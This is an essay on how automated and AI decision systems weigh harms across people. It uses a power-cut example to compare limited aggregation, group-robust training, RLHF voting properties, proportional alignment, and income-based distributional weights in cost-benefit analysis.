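Each person's harm weight is 1 if their harm is at least some fraction of the largest harm on the other side, and 0 otherwise. A headache can count against an earache but not against a death, so equal harms don't always count equally. But the weight depends only on the sizes of the harms, so a group gains nothing from being rich or well connected.

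Suppose a power grid's software scores a spoiled freezer as 2 units of harm and the death of someone on a home ventilator as 50,000. If the software simply added up harms, it would let that person die to save 25,001 freezers. Under limited aggregation, the general name for views like Voorhoeve's, no number of spoiled freezers could outweigh the death.

*Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2015) proposes a test for where the cut-off should be. Suppose the person with the weaker claim controls the resources and cares about herself as much as morality allows. Her claim is relevant if she may meet it instead of a stranger's stronger claim. She may cure her own paraplegia rather than save a stranger's life, so paraplegia is relevant to death, but she may not let the stranger die to treat her own headache, so headaches are irrelevant.

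In an online survey, 532 people judged whether preventing enough cases of paraplegia, or enough mild headaches, could justify letting one young adult die. About 64% said yes for paraplegia and no for headaches, as limited aggregation predicts. Another 31% said no to both, and only 4% said yes to both, as someone who simply adds up harms would. The respondents were mainly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list, and Voorhoeve suspects that people interested in the topic were more likely to answer. The survey is therefore weak evidence about the general public, but it shows that many people who think about these questions reject adding up harms without limit.

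### Trouble with the cut-off

In the examples so far, everyone within a group has the same problem. *On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin, 2017) shows that mixed groups cause difficulties. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a death counts as 95, a severe impairment as 10 and a mild impairment as 1.1. Suppose also that a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest claim competing against it. Group A has one dying person and group B has ten people facing severe impairment. We should save B, because its claims total 100 and A's total 95.

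Suppose we now add ten people facing mild impairment to each group. The ten in A count because they compete with severe impairments, so A's total rises to 106. The ten in B don't count because they compete with a death, so B's total stays at 100. We should now save A, even though we added the same harms to both groups.

One might instead compare every claim with the strongest claim on either side. Ten mild impairments then outweigh one severe impairment, by 11 to 10. But if we add one dying person to each side, the mild impairments stop counting and the side with the severe impairment wins, by 105 to 95. Joe Horton uses similar reversals to argue that limited aggregation faces a "fatal dilemma". Hart's *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* rejects that description. Even if the reversals aren't fatal, they are awkward for software, because its choice may depend on whether someone has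 entered identical harms on both sides.

Risk is a more serious problem for AI systems. Voorhoeve's 2015 paper covers only decisions whose results are certain, but a grid operator rarely knows that a particular cut will kill someone. If we treat a tiny risk of death like a death, preventing inconvenience could almost never justify taking that risk, and nobody could run a road or a power station. If we multiply the risk by the size of the harm instead, a one in 100,000 chance of losing 50,000 units counts as half a unit, which is less than the harm of a freezer losing power.

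Tomlin reports that Michael Otsuka would refuse to add up many people's low risks of death to outweigh one person's certain serious harm. That is hard to accept when the numbers are large, since a one in 100,000 risk to a million people means about ten deaths. Limited aggregation is therefore reasonable in software only when a known person faces a grave and nearly certain harm and the alternative is trivial for everybody else.

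### Groups that always lose

Adding up harms can also hide who suffers them. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. The victims are in effect random under one policy, while under the other they all belong to a single group, such as poor African-Americans. Most people would judge the policies very differently, even though the total harm is the same.

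This matters more when a system makes the same kind of decision repeatedly. Political theorists call a group whose members keep losing a "persistent minority". Abizadeh's *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* argues that identifying democracy with majority rule conflicts with political equality and rests on a view of power that leaves out the power of numbers, which is roughly the power a voter gains when many others want the same thing. For example, a southerner whose district always loses has as many votes as a northerner but is much less likely to get what she wants.

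One remedy is to give people power in proportion to their stake in a decision, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose in *Democracy and Proportionality*. They measure stakes by human flourishing rather than money, and feeling strongly about an issue does not by itself give someone a stake. In a national election everyone's stakes are roughly similar, so equal votes are right. Towns should decide local matters, and individuals should decide what to believe, because other people have little or no stake in either. The principle also explains what is wrong when a majority with little to lose imposes a great loss on a minority.

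They show that votes weighted in this way reproduce a social welfare function. Let Iᵢ(x) measure how person i's interests fare under option x, and let f be an increasing function, such as a square root, that can give priority to the worse off. In a vote between x and y, give person i this many votes:

|f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|

If everyone votes for whichever option is better for them, the votes for x minus the votes for y come to

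Σ [f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))]

so x wins exactly when its total score is higher. Because every option has a single score, there can be no cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as there can be under ordinary majority rule. In the power-cut example, with no priority for the worse off, each northerner gets two votes and each southerner gets six. South keeps its power by 24,000 votes to 20,000.

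This would be an odd voting system, though. The weights change with every pair of options, so someone would have to know everybody's stakes in advance, and anyone who knew them could add up the harms without holding a vote. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, also object to this way of weighting votes and defend another version of proportionality. The idea seems most useful as a rough guide to who should have a say. It leaves open the institutional question of who would assign the weights.

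Equal consideration can create a persistent loser as well. If the same shortage happens four times, a plain sum cuts off North each time. Parfit holds that past pains matter when we are deciding how to distribute future ones, so a system that follows this view needs a record of who has already suffered. Here are three ways of handling four shortages:

| Policy | Harm to each northerner | Harm to each southerner | Total harm |
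|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote every time | 0 | 24 | 96,000 |
| Smallest harm every time | 8 | 0 | 80,000 |
| Three cuts to North, one to South | 6 | 6 | 84,000 |

Sharing the cuts so that everyone suffers equally does only 5% more harm than the minimum, while the majority vote does 20% more and puts all of it on the smaller district.

### How average loss treats five per cent of the data

Machine learning usually involves no vote, but group size still affects the result, because most training minimises the average loss over all the examples. If group g makes up a share p₍g₎ of the data and has an average loss of L₍g₎, training minimises

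L = Σ p₍g₎L₍g₎

so a group with 5% of the data supplies 5% of the weight.

Suppose an electricity company uses a voice system to take calls about faults, and the system must learn how many seconds of silence mean that a caller has finished. For 95% of callers the best wait is one second. The other 5% stammer, and for them it is three seconds. If the loss is the square of the gap between the actual wait and a caller's best one, the system minimises

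0.95(t − 1)² + 0.05(t − 3)²

The answer is t = 1.1, which is 5% of the way from one second to three. The loss is 0.01 for most callers and 3.61 for those who stammer.

The five callers would have no influence if the loss were the gap itself rather than its square. Each extra tenth of a second would then widen the gap by a tenth for 95 callers and narrow it by a tenth for five, so the system would stay at one second. A group with 5% of the weight would get the same result as if it didn't exist, just as in a majority vote, although nobody programmed one.

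In both versions every recorded caller has the same weight. But callers whom the system keeps interrupting may hang up and stop calling. If people who stammer are 10% of the company's customers but 5% of its recorded calls, each of them has slightly less than half the weight of a customer who doesn't. Collecting more calls from them or giving their existing calls more weight would correct this.

A better model might remove the conflict. If the system can recognise a stammer from the first few words, it can wait three seconds for those callers and one second for everyone else. Group shares matter most when one setting has to serve everyone, or when the system lacks the information to tell people apart.

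### Training for the worst-off group

Another approach is to minimise the loss of whichever group does worst. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, illustrates this with a game based on Rawls's veil of ignorance. One player designs a world, and an opponent then chooses which of its inhabitants the designer will become. The designer's best strategy is to make the worst position as good as possible. Restricting the opponent's choice produces milder objectives, including the ordinary average.

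Cousins also uses a family of objectives that lie between the average and the worst case:

M = (Σ p₍g₎L₍g₎ᵏ)^(1/k)

With k = 1 this is the average loss. As k increases, larger losses matter more, and in the limit only the largest one does. For the voice system, the results are:

| Objective | Wait | Loss, most callers | Loss, callers who stammer | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (k = 1) | 1.10 s | 0.01 | 3.61 | 0.19 |
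| In between (k = 2) | 1.55 s | 0.30 | 2.12 | 0.39 |
| Worst group only | 2.00 s | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Minimising a weighted average would produce a two-second wait only if each caller who stammers counted 19 times as much as any other caller. For the intermediate objective, the weight would be about seven. Worst-group training therefore keeps a group's small size from reducing its protection, but only by giving harms to its members much more weight than harms to other people. A strong priority for the worse off can justify that difference, but literal equal consideration cannot.

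It also makes the choice of groups very important. A group of eight people whose recordings are mostly noise might have the highest loss in the data, and training would concentrate on them. If nothing can reduce their loss, improvements for everyone else don't change the objective. The intermediate objectives are less vulnerable to this because every group's loss still affects them.

Researchers working on "minimax fair learning" developed such objectives for prediction models in 2021 and 2022. By 2024 others had applied the idea to language models by maximising the satisfaction of the least satisfied group of raters. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that these methods generally require knowing which group each rater belongs to. Often nobody has recorded this, and the relevant groups may not match any category on a form.

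### How pooled raters produce a majority

Developers shape a language model's behaviour partly through preference learning, which means training it on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they pool the judgements of many raters and fit a reward r to each answer, so that the probability of a rater preferring answer i to answer j is

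P(i ≻ j) = eʳⁱ / (eʳⁱ + eʳʲ)

They then train the model to produce answers with high rewards.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. The fitted rewards differ by the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41. The rewards preserve the size of the disagreement, but a model that simply maximises reward gives answer A every time, as it would if the split were 51% to 49%.

Developers usually soften this with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If that model gave A and B equally often, the trained model gives them in the ratio 1.5^(1/λ) to 1, where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1 the split is 60/40, as it was among the raters. With λ = 0.1 the model gives A about 98% of the time. So λ, which developers may choose for other reasons, also determines how often the minority gets its preferred answer.

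When there are more than two answers, the majority doesn't always win. Kim and colleagues prove that the standard method without the penalty amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer one point for each rival that a rater ranks below it. Suppose 60 raters rank the answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. A gets two points from each of the 60, or 120. B gets one point from each of the 60 and two from each of the 40, or 140. C gets 40. The model will always give B, although a majority prefers A to each of the others.

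B seems a reasonable compromise here, since it is everyone's first or second choice. But the 40 raters could have ranked A last tactically, to help B. A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a head-to-head comparison. It would choose A every time in this example, and when there are only two answers, it always chooses the one the majority prefers, however small that majority is.

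### Answers in proportion to the population

Kim and colleagues want a model to reflect the whole population of raters without needing labels for groups. They call their requirement population-proportional alignment:

π(yₖ)/wₖ ≥ α

Here wₖ is the share of raters whose favourite answer is yₖ, π(yₖ) is the probability that the model gives that answer, and α is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. If α is 1, each answer's probability is at least its share of supporters, so the probabilities match the shares exactly. If α is 0.5, every group of supporters gets at least half its share. Neither the standard method nor Nash learning guarantees any positive α, because both can give a large minority's favourite answer zero probability.

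Raters compare pairs of answers, and different populations can produce identical comparisons, so the method works with an upper limit on each group's share. Everyone whose favourite is A will prefer it to every rival, so the share of such people cannot exceed A's lowest score in any head-to-head comparison. The model then gives each answer with a probability proportional to its limit. In the three-answer example, A's lowest score is 60%, B's is 40% and C's is zero, since all 100 raters prefer B to C. The model gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, which matches the raters' favourites exactly.

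However, Kim and colleagues prove that with M possible answers, no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population, which is 0.2 for ten answers. They also show that a group with share wₖ can raise its favourite's probability to at most (1 + wₖ)/2 by misreporting its preferences, so a group with a 20% share could never get above 60%.

They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The standard method's choices beat a randomly chosen film in 78% of comparisons, but its α was zero. The proportional method won 60% of comparisons and had an α of 0.49, so even the worst-served group got about half its share. An adjustable setting produces results between these extremes. The proportional method therefore does substantially worse, at least if success means how often raters prefer the output.

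The evidence from language models is weaker. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model on invented preferences about ten colours. The proportional method raised α from zero to only 0.09 and lowered the win rate against the original model from 86% to 62%. On a standard set of prompts, α rose from 0.38 to 0.50 for preferences about style, but only from 0.13 to 0.14 for preferences about expertise level. GPT-4.1, not people, supplied the comparisons in this second test.

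Population-proportional alignment also counts people's first choices, not how much each outcome would harm them. Suppose 95% of people who ask about a painkiller prefer a short answer without a warning about kidney disease, and the other 5% have kidney disease and need the warning. The standard method might never include the warning, while an exactly proportional model would include it one time in twenty. If a missing warning harms someone with kidney disease more than 19 times as much as an unnecessary one harms anyone else, minimizing total harm with equal weights would mean including it every time.

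A proportional lottery between North and South has the same weakness. The 10,000 northerners want the cut to fall on South, so the lottery would cut off South in 71% of shortages. The expected harm would be about 22,900 units, compared with 20,000 for always cutting off North. Each southerner would expect to lose 4.3 units, and each northerner 0.6. Proportionality is a poor rule for deciding who gets hurt, though it is well suited to matters of taste such as films, where a minority loses little if it gets its way only some of the time.

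### Equal approval from each side

A method for choosing answers can also ignore group size entirely. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes that when someone asks about a controversial topic, an AI system should give the answer with "maximum equal approval". People approve an answer if they think it fairly includes their side's perspective, even if they disagree with it. The system looks for the answer that the same percentage of each side approves, with that percentage as high as possible.

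Suppose 90% of the population is on one side of a debate. On that side, 80% of people approve of one answer, compared with 20% on the other side. A second answer has 55% approval on each side. A pooled survey would favour the first answer, by 74% to 55%, but maximum equal approval selects the second. It gives each person on the smaller side nine times as much influence as a person on the larger side. Stray justifies this by the equal dignity of the people who hold the views, not by claiming that the views are equally good.

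Someone still has to decide what the sides are. Stray suggests that software could find them in data, for example by grouping people with similar opinions, but thinks a system may be able to consider only three to five. Stray would include a position only if many people hold it or it has consequences for many people. Otherwise, a tiny faction that approves of nothing except its own propaganda would reduce the highest approval level that all sides could share to almost zero. Group size therefore still helps determine which positions are included, and someone could exploit this by making a fringe view look popular in the training data.

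The proposal also depends on the fact that one text can describe several views fairly. Northerners and southerners might both approve of an account of why the grid is short of power, but the account would not settle which of them goes without electricity.

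## Economic weight: willingness to pay, income and contribution

One way to decide which of two districts loses its electricity is to find out how much the people in each would pay to keep it on, and cut off the district with the smaller total. A person's willingness to pay is the most money they would give up to avoid a harm. This measure puts spoiled food, lost working hours and a cold night on a single scale, and it relies on people's own judgement of what matters to them. But it depends on how much money people have as well as on how much they would suffer.

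Economic contribution, meaning what people produce, pay or earn for others, can also affect the weight given to a harm. Some people think that those who contribute more have earned more protection. This argument favours different people from one based on willingness to pay. A retired heiress who produces nothing may be willing to pay a lot to avoid a blackout, while a sewage worker on whom the whole city depends may be able to pay very little.

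### How analysts price a harm

A policy passes a cost-benefit analysis if the total amount people would pay for its benefits exceeds its costs. Analysts use market prices where they can. For a flood barrier, they typically value the benefit at the cost of replacing the buildings it protects.

Liscow and Sunstein (2024), in *Efficiency vs. Welfare in Benefit–Cost Analysis*, show how benefit–cost analysis can favor wealthy towns that apply for US federal grants. A wealthy town and a poor town each ask for $40 million, the first for a levee and the second to reduce the risk of wildfire. The levee passes and the wildfire project fails because the wealthy town's houses are worth more. Yet a $200,000 loss may take everything a poor family has and matter little to a rich one. An AI system that ranked projects by the dollar value of the damage they prevent would make the same choices, even with no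 explicit reference to wealth in its code.

Economists look at how people trade money against small risks of death, because nobody sells protection from certain death. Suppose 10,000 workers take jobs with an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year, and each wants an extra $1,200 a year in return. Together they receive an extra $12 million a year, and on average one of them dies each year from the added risk. Economists call that $12 million the value of a statistical life.

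Poorer people usually accept less money for a given risk, so this figure would be lower for them if analysts calculated it separately by income. US agencies use a single figure of about this size for rich and poor alike, and they abandoned an attempt to use a lower one for older people.

### Compensation that nobody has to pay

Nearly every policy makes somebody worse off. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for such cases. A policy passes if the winners gain enough that they could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually do so. If a project brings some people $500 million and costs others $200 million, it passes, because the winners could pay the losers $200 million and keep $300 million.

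Suppose a southerner would pay $1 to avoid a unit of harm from the power cut. If willingness to pay is proportional to income, a northerner, who earns three times as much, would pay $3. North's total is then 10,000 × 2 × $3 = $60,000, and South's is 4,000 × 6 × $1 = $24,000. The system cuts off South, although this does more harm than cutting off North, because adding up dollars counts each unit of harm to a northerner three times as much as a unit of harm to a southerner.

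Each person in this example would pay $6 to keep the power on, which would spare a northerner two units of harm and a southerner six. The dollar totals therefore depend only on the number of people in each district, as a majority vote would.

The test's result can also depend on who owns what at the start. Suppose a farmer who owns a well wouldn't sell it for less than $60,000, and a golf club would pay at most $50,000 for it. The test leaves the well with the farmer. But if the club had owned the well instead, the farmer might be able to raise only $20,000 to buy it, and the test would leave it with the club. Economists have made such criticisms of the Kaldor-Hicks test for decades, in a literature that *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Distributional Weights* traces to a 1941 article by Tibor Scitovsky.

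Choi, in *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias*, replies that the test gives definite results and needs no particular starting point to identify which states of the world are efficient. In the example, both states are efficient because no sale would benefit both sides. That may clear the test of incoherence, but it doesn't help an official decide who should get a newly drilled well.

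### The case for maximising total value

The best argument for adding up dollars is that the people who gain can compensate the people who lose. Suppose the grid operator cuts off South, charges each northerner $3 and divides the $30,000 among the southerners. Each southerner receives $7.50 for a cut they would have paid $6 to avoid. Each northerner pays $3 to keep power worth $6 to them. If the southerners would accept about as much money for the cut as they would pay to avoid it, all 14,000 people prefer this to cutting off North.

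It would be wasteful to refuse such a deal in order to help the poor. On this view, regulators should maximize the total, and the government should then help people with low incomes through taxes and benefits. Elected legislators can debate a tax rate openly, but hardly anyone will notice a multiplier in a grid operator's software.

Taxing people more as they earn more gives them less reason to earn, which reduces the total resources available to society. Economists call this a deadweight loss. *Redistributive Regulations and Deadweight Loss* (Hemel, 2024) explains that a safety rule generally can't help poor people without causing the same kind of loss. If a rule gives people less protection as their income rises, a pay rise is worth less to them, so the rule discourages work as a higher tax would. It may also prevent people from getting the things they value most.

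Hemel makes an exception for rules that depend on something people cannot change by earning more. Taller Americans earn more on average, so a rule requiring more legroom on aeroplanes would tend to favour richer people. But earning more doesn't make anyone taller, so the rule wouldn't affect the incentive to earn. For the same reason, a system that protects someone because they depend on a ventilator should have little effect on how much people work. The technical argument is therefore a strong objection to weighting harms by income, but only a weak objection to counting severe harms as severe.

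### When the transfer never comes

The southerners in the example are better off only if somebody pays them. According to Liscow and Sunstein, the old version of Circular A-94, the US government's guidance on analysing federal spending, was explicitly based on the premise that gainers could compensate losers. Analysts were supposed to state whether any compensation would take place, but as far as Liscow and Sunstein know, none ever did. They add that regulators typically lack the legal authority to compensate anyone.

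An electricity company can compensate the people it disconnects more easily than most regulators could, because it can add a charge to one district's bills and a credit to the other's. If it does this every time, the residents of South have much less to complain about. But a system that can choose whom to disconnect and cannot move money should not assume that a legislature will compensate them. The legislature may never learn that South lost power, and a general tax cut for people on low incomes wouldn't be aimed at those who were disconnected.

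Some harms also cannot be compensated. If the cut kills a southerner who depends on a ventilator, no credit on the bill will make up for it. In such a case, the amount people would pay to avoid the harm also differs greatly from the amount they would accept to suffer it. Someone with $2,000 can pay at most $2,000, plus whatever they can borrow, to stay alive, but might refuse any sum in exchange for certain death. A system that uses the amount the person would pay treats their poverty as evidence that their life matters less to them.

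### A multiplier for dollars

Some economists keep the dollars and correct them. A distributional weight is a multiplier that raises the value of a dollar for poorer people and lowers it for richer ones. In November 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies analyse their rules, included a formula for such weights in a new version of its main guidance, Circular A-4:

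wᵢ = (yᵢ / y_median)^−ε

Here yᵢ is a group's income, y_median is the national median, and ε measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable as income rises. If ε is 0, a dollar is worth the same to everyone. If ε is 1, doubling a person's income halves the value of an extra dollar to them. OMB chose 1.4, so doubling income reduces that value by about 62%.

If the median income in the power-cut example is $60,000, then ε = 1 gives North a weight of 0.67 and South a weight of 2. With ε = 1.4 the weights are about 0.57 and 2.64.

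| Method | Loss if North is cut off | Loss if South is cut off | South's loss divided by North's | District the system cuts off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, equal weights | 20,000 | 24,000 | 1.2 | North |
| Dollars | 60,000 | 24,000 | 0.4 | South |
| Weighted dollars, ε = 1 | 40,000 | 48,000 | 1.2 | North |
| Weighted dollars, ε = 1.4 | 34,000 | 63,300 | 1.9 | North |

With ε = 1 the weights exactly cancel the effect of income on what people would pay, and the ratio returns to 1.2. With ε = 1.4 they overshoot, and each unit of a southerner's harm counts about 1.55 times as much as a northerner's. More generally, if willingness to pay rises with income to the power η, the method gives people a harm weight proportional to

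yᵢ^(η − ε)

so harms count equally only when ε equals η. In this example η is 1. Any ε below about 0.83 would still leave South in the dark.

We know ε = 1 is right here only because the example states how much harm each person suffers. In practice, analysts usually see only the dollar amounts. If they assume ε = 1.4, they will infer that a southerner's $6 represents about 4.7 times as much harm as a northerner's $6, when here it represents three times as much.

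OMB's weights become extreme at high and low incomes. With a median income of $75,000, a dollar counts as $4.66 for a household on $25,000 and as less than three cents for a household on $1 million. If each household owned a house worth one year's income, the $25,000 house would count as about $116,000 and the $1 million house as about $27,000. Spending $100,000 to protect the cheaper house would then pass the cost-benefit test. Its owners would probably prefer $50,000 in cash, which is a good reason to use direct payments where they are actually available.

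### The dispute over Circular A-4

*What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (Blomquist, 2025) collects comments from the nine outside experts OMB asked to review its draft. Blomquist was one of the nine and selected the quotations, but they leave little doubt that most of the group opposed using weights in an agency's main analysis. Several would have allowed a weighted estimate as a supplement. Christina Romer asked agencies to report costs and benefits for each income group before applying any weights, so that others could see what the weights changed.

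The economist Kip Viscusi wanted OMB to drop the weights altogether because, as he argues in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* (2025), they ignore redistribution that is already taking place. If the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to income, the national average is 1.9 times the value for a worker at the 10th percentile of income and 1.4 times the value for a worker at the 25th. Adding OMB's weights on top would have produced absurd results. A life valued at $12 million would have been revalued at about $56 million for someone in a household on $25,000 and $320,000 for someone in a household on $1 million.

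In the final version, OMB avoided that result by telling agencies not to weight a uniform value of life. It reasoned that η and ε are equal for risks of death, so the two effects cancel. That justification is weak, because most studies of American wages put η at about 0.5 to 0.7, well below the 1.4 used for ε. The rule is still sensible, and a better reason for it is that death is as bad for a poor person as for a rich one. Viscusi's objection is also weaker for property, because analyses usually value each house at its own market price, as in the case of the levee and the wildfire, and not at an average that raises the value of the cheaper one.

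A deeper objection is that nobody can measure ε. Viscusi accepts that an extra dollar generally matters less to a person as they get richer, but says the evidence for comparisons between people is less clear. In *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, Hammitt (2026) argues that we can't infer even one person's ε from their behaviour without strong assumptions.

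Suppose a woman is indifferent between a guaranteed income of $40,000 and an even chance of $20,000 or $80,000. Economists often infer that going from $20,000 to $40,000 would improve her life as much as going from $40,000 to $80,000, which gives ε = 1. But she could also be indifferent if every dollar improved her life by the same amount and she disliked risk.

The other methods have similar gaps. Surveys that ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10 help only if a step from 5 to 6 is the same size as a step from 8 to 9, and the same size for everybody. Tax rates reflect how much legislators care about different taxpayers, which may differ from how much those taxpayers value a dollar. Hammitt notes that the philosophers Matthew Adler and John Broome avoid the problem of risk by assuming that a person is neutral towards risks to their own well-being. But this is an assumption about what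 well-being is, and observing the woman's choices could not confirm it. Hammitt concludes that analysts must choose weights by judgement.

Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, thinks this kind of judgement belongs to politicians. In his view, analysts should report whether a rule increases total net benefit and, separately, who gains and who loses. A single weighted figure would combine the two, so a reader could not tell whether a rule passed because it was efficient or because it helped the poor.

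Defenders of weighting can answer part of this by pointing out that setting ε to zero is also a judgement, and a much less plausible one than 1 or 1.4. Scott Farrow, one of the reviewers Blomquist quotes, called the zero an assumption, but he wanted OMB to keep it in the main analysis for continuity and thought the draft had not supported 1.4. Acland and Greenberg's *Elasticity of Marginal Utility of Income for Distributional Weighting and Social Discounting* also separates two kinds of weight that critics tend to confuse. "Utility-weights" correct for differences in how much well-being a dollar measures for different people, while "equity-weights" express extra moral concern for the poor. Acland and Greenberg regard only equity-weights as a value judgement. Hammitt's argument shows that utility-weights need judgement too, but the distinction is still useful, because someone who wants every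 unit of harm to count equally has a reason to use utility-weights but not equity-weights.

Weighting also changes fewer decisions than either side might expect. *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective* (Acland, 2025) uses an ε of 1.6 and limits all weights to between 0.2 and 5, so that effects on very poor people don't dominate the result. Acland admits that these limits are arbitrary. For a proposed rule to protect workers from heat, weighting raised the ratio of benefits to costs only from 1.18 to 1.29, because workers in hot jobs were not especially poor and the people who bore the costs were not especially rich.

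Acland's results for a rule on teachers' pay in Head Start, a federal programme for young children from poor families, are more striking but less reliable. Without weights, the benefits were 62% of the costs. Acland reports that weighting raises the ratio of benefits to costs to 1.015, just above breaking even. But the weights in the same report, 0.713 for the teachers and 0.509 for taxpayers, give a ratio of only about 0.87. The report also leaves out any benefit to the children, whose households had a weight above 4, so even a fairly small benefit to them could determine whether the weighted benefits exceed the costs.

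Hemel (2025) proposes that a standard should count both the benefits and the costs of redistribution, or neither. The 2023 Circular failed this test because it counted the gain from moving a dollar to a poorer person but not the deadweight loss. Traditional cost-benefit analysis, which leaves out both, and a full welfare analysis, which includes both, both pass. Hemel thinks the choice between those two depends largely on political conditions, such as how accountable an agency is to voters.

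The Trump administration withdrew the new Circular A-4 in early 2025 and restored the 2003 version. Circular A-94, the companion circular on federal spending, contained the same formula but had drawn only 50 public comments, compared with 4,492 for Circular A-4. In May 2025, Robinson noted in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that the administration had not withdrawn Circular A-94. In *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025), economists suggested that agencies work with the National Science Foundation on model analyses for different types of rule, which would at least show how the weights affect results in practice.

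Refusing to put a price on a harm can be worse than pricing it badly. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency decided to stop calculating the economic value of health benefits when it sets limits on air pollution. If an analysis still includes a power station's costs in dollars but gives no figure for its neighbours' asthma, the asthma has a weight of zero in the total, even if officials think it matters.

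An AI system can often avoid the argument about ε by not measuring harms in dollars. A grid operator can count harms directly by estimating how cold homes will get and how many people rely on medical equipment. To compare those harms with the cost of a new generator in dollars, it can use one average price per unit of harm for everyone, which is how the uniform value of life already works. William Pizer, another of OMB's reviewers, suggested using national averages for goods that have no market price, because they deal with some of the unfairness without the same difficulties as weights.

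### Cheaper lives in poorer countries

Using one value of life for everyone within a country is fairly uncontroversial. But economists who compare harms across countries have often used different values for different countries, and in 1995 this caused a public dispute at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

A chapter of the IPCC's second report summarised dollar estimates of the damage from climate change. The estimates valued a statistical life at about $1.5 million in rich countries and at a tenth of that or less in the poorest. At a ratio of ten to one, a policy that prevented one death in Germany and caused nine in Bangladesh would show a net benefit. Campaigners at the Global Commons Institute in London and delegates from several developing countries objected strongly. The chapter's economists, led by David Pearce,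 refused to change it. In their summary of the report, governments stated that there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries.

Pearce and his colleagues had a serious defence, which was that the figures described what people would pay out of their own incomes for a little more safety. If a poor country's government spent $1.5 million of its citizens' money on each life it saved, it would be paying more for safety than those citizens would, and leaving them less to spend on food and schools. The lower figure may be right for a decision about a local road, where the same people pay for the safety and benefit from it.

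With climate change, one group creates the risk and another bears it. We can use what Bangladeshis can afford to pay for safety to work out how they should spend their own budget, but not how much danger Germans may impose on them. The power cut is similar, because the system is deciding whether southerners should suffer so that other people don't have to. Southerners aren't being asked to choose between electricity and other things they could buy.

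Samuel Fankhauser, Richard Tol and Pearce, who helped write the chapter, published damage estimates with distributional weights in 1997. If the value of life rises in proportion to income and ε is 1, the weights make every death count equally, as they do for the two districts. The practice of adjusting the value of life for income has continued, though. According to Viscusi, the Environmental Protection Agency's 2022 analysis of the cost of carbon emissions used the American value of life for deaths in the United States and income-adjusted values for deaths elsewhere.

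### Weights that keep everyone where they are

Climate economists also deliberately use weights that favour the rich. Many of their models divide the world into regions and calculate the path of investment and emissions that gives the highest total well-being. If a dollar matters more to poor people, a model with equal weights will produce a plan that moves enormous sums from rich regions to poor ones. The modellers favour rich regions to avoid this result, because they want a carbon price rather than a way to equalise the world's incomes.

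To prevent this, several well-known models use Negishi weights, which come from work by the economist Takashi Negishi in 1960. Each region's well-being gets a weight equal to one divided by the value of an extra dollar there:

wᵢ = 1 / u′(cᵢ)

where cᵢ is consumption per person and u′(cᵢ) is how much an extra dollar of consumption adds to well-being. An extra dollar then raises the total score by wᵢu′(cᵢ), which is 1 everywhere, so the model sees no gain in moving money from one region to another.

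In the simplest case, where ε is 1, a person's Negishi weight is proportional to their consumption. If people in one region consume $60,000 a year and people in another consume $3,000, the same loss of well-being counts twenty times as much in the first. Because these weights multiply well-being and rise with income, they undo the effect of the distributional weights in Circular A-4, which multiply dollars and fall as income rises. If we applied Negishi weights to the power cut, using income as the measure of consumption, each northerner would count three times as much as a southerner. The totals would again be 60,000 and 24,000, and South would lose its power.

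A climate model can reasonably assume that rich countries will not give away most of their income, and modellers can cite this in defence of Negishi weights. But the weights build that assumption into the value of people's well-being, so the model also counts a drowned village in a poor country for less when it calculates how much warming to allow. A modeller who doesn't expect large transfers can instead add a constraint that forbids them and leave everyone's weight equal. The model would then calculate the best climate policy for an unequal world without counting harm to the poor for less.

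### The Seattle dialysis committee

Before economists adopted the value of a statistical life, analysts often valued a death by the earnings the person would lose, a measure of economic contribution. This made a banker's life worth many times a cleaner's and gave almost no value to the lives of retirees or people who looked after children at home.

The best-known attempt to ration treatment by contribution took place in Seattle. In 1960 the doctor Belding Scribner developed a tube that stayed in a patient's arm, so that people with permanent kidney failure could use a dialysis machine repeatedly and live for years. A treatment centre opened in 1962 with far more suitable patients than places. Doctors first ruled out people they considered medically unsuitable. An anonymous committee of seven, six of whom were not doctors, then decided who among the rest would get a place and who would die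 without one.

The committee had no fixed formula. The journalist Shana Alexander reported in *Life* magazine in 1962 that its members considered factors including age, sex, marital status, number of dependants, income, net worth, education, occupation, past performance and future potential.

Some of these may be evidence of harm to other people. A patient's three children will suffer if their parent dies, and a system that counts everyone should include their loss, just as it should include the patients a nurse would save. A patient's net worth shows roughly how well the children could manage without their parent, which would be a reason to favour the poorer parent. But a committee looking for solid citizens is likely to count wealth in a patient's favour.

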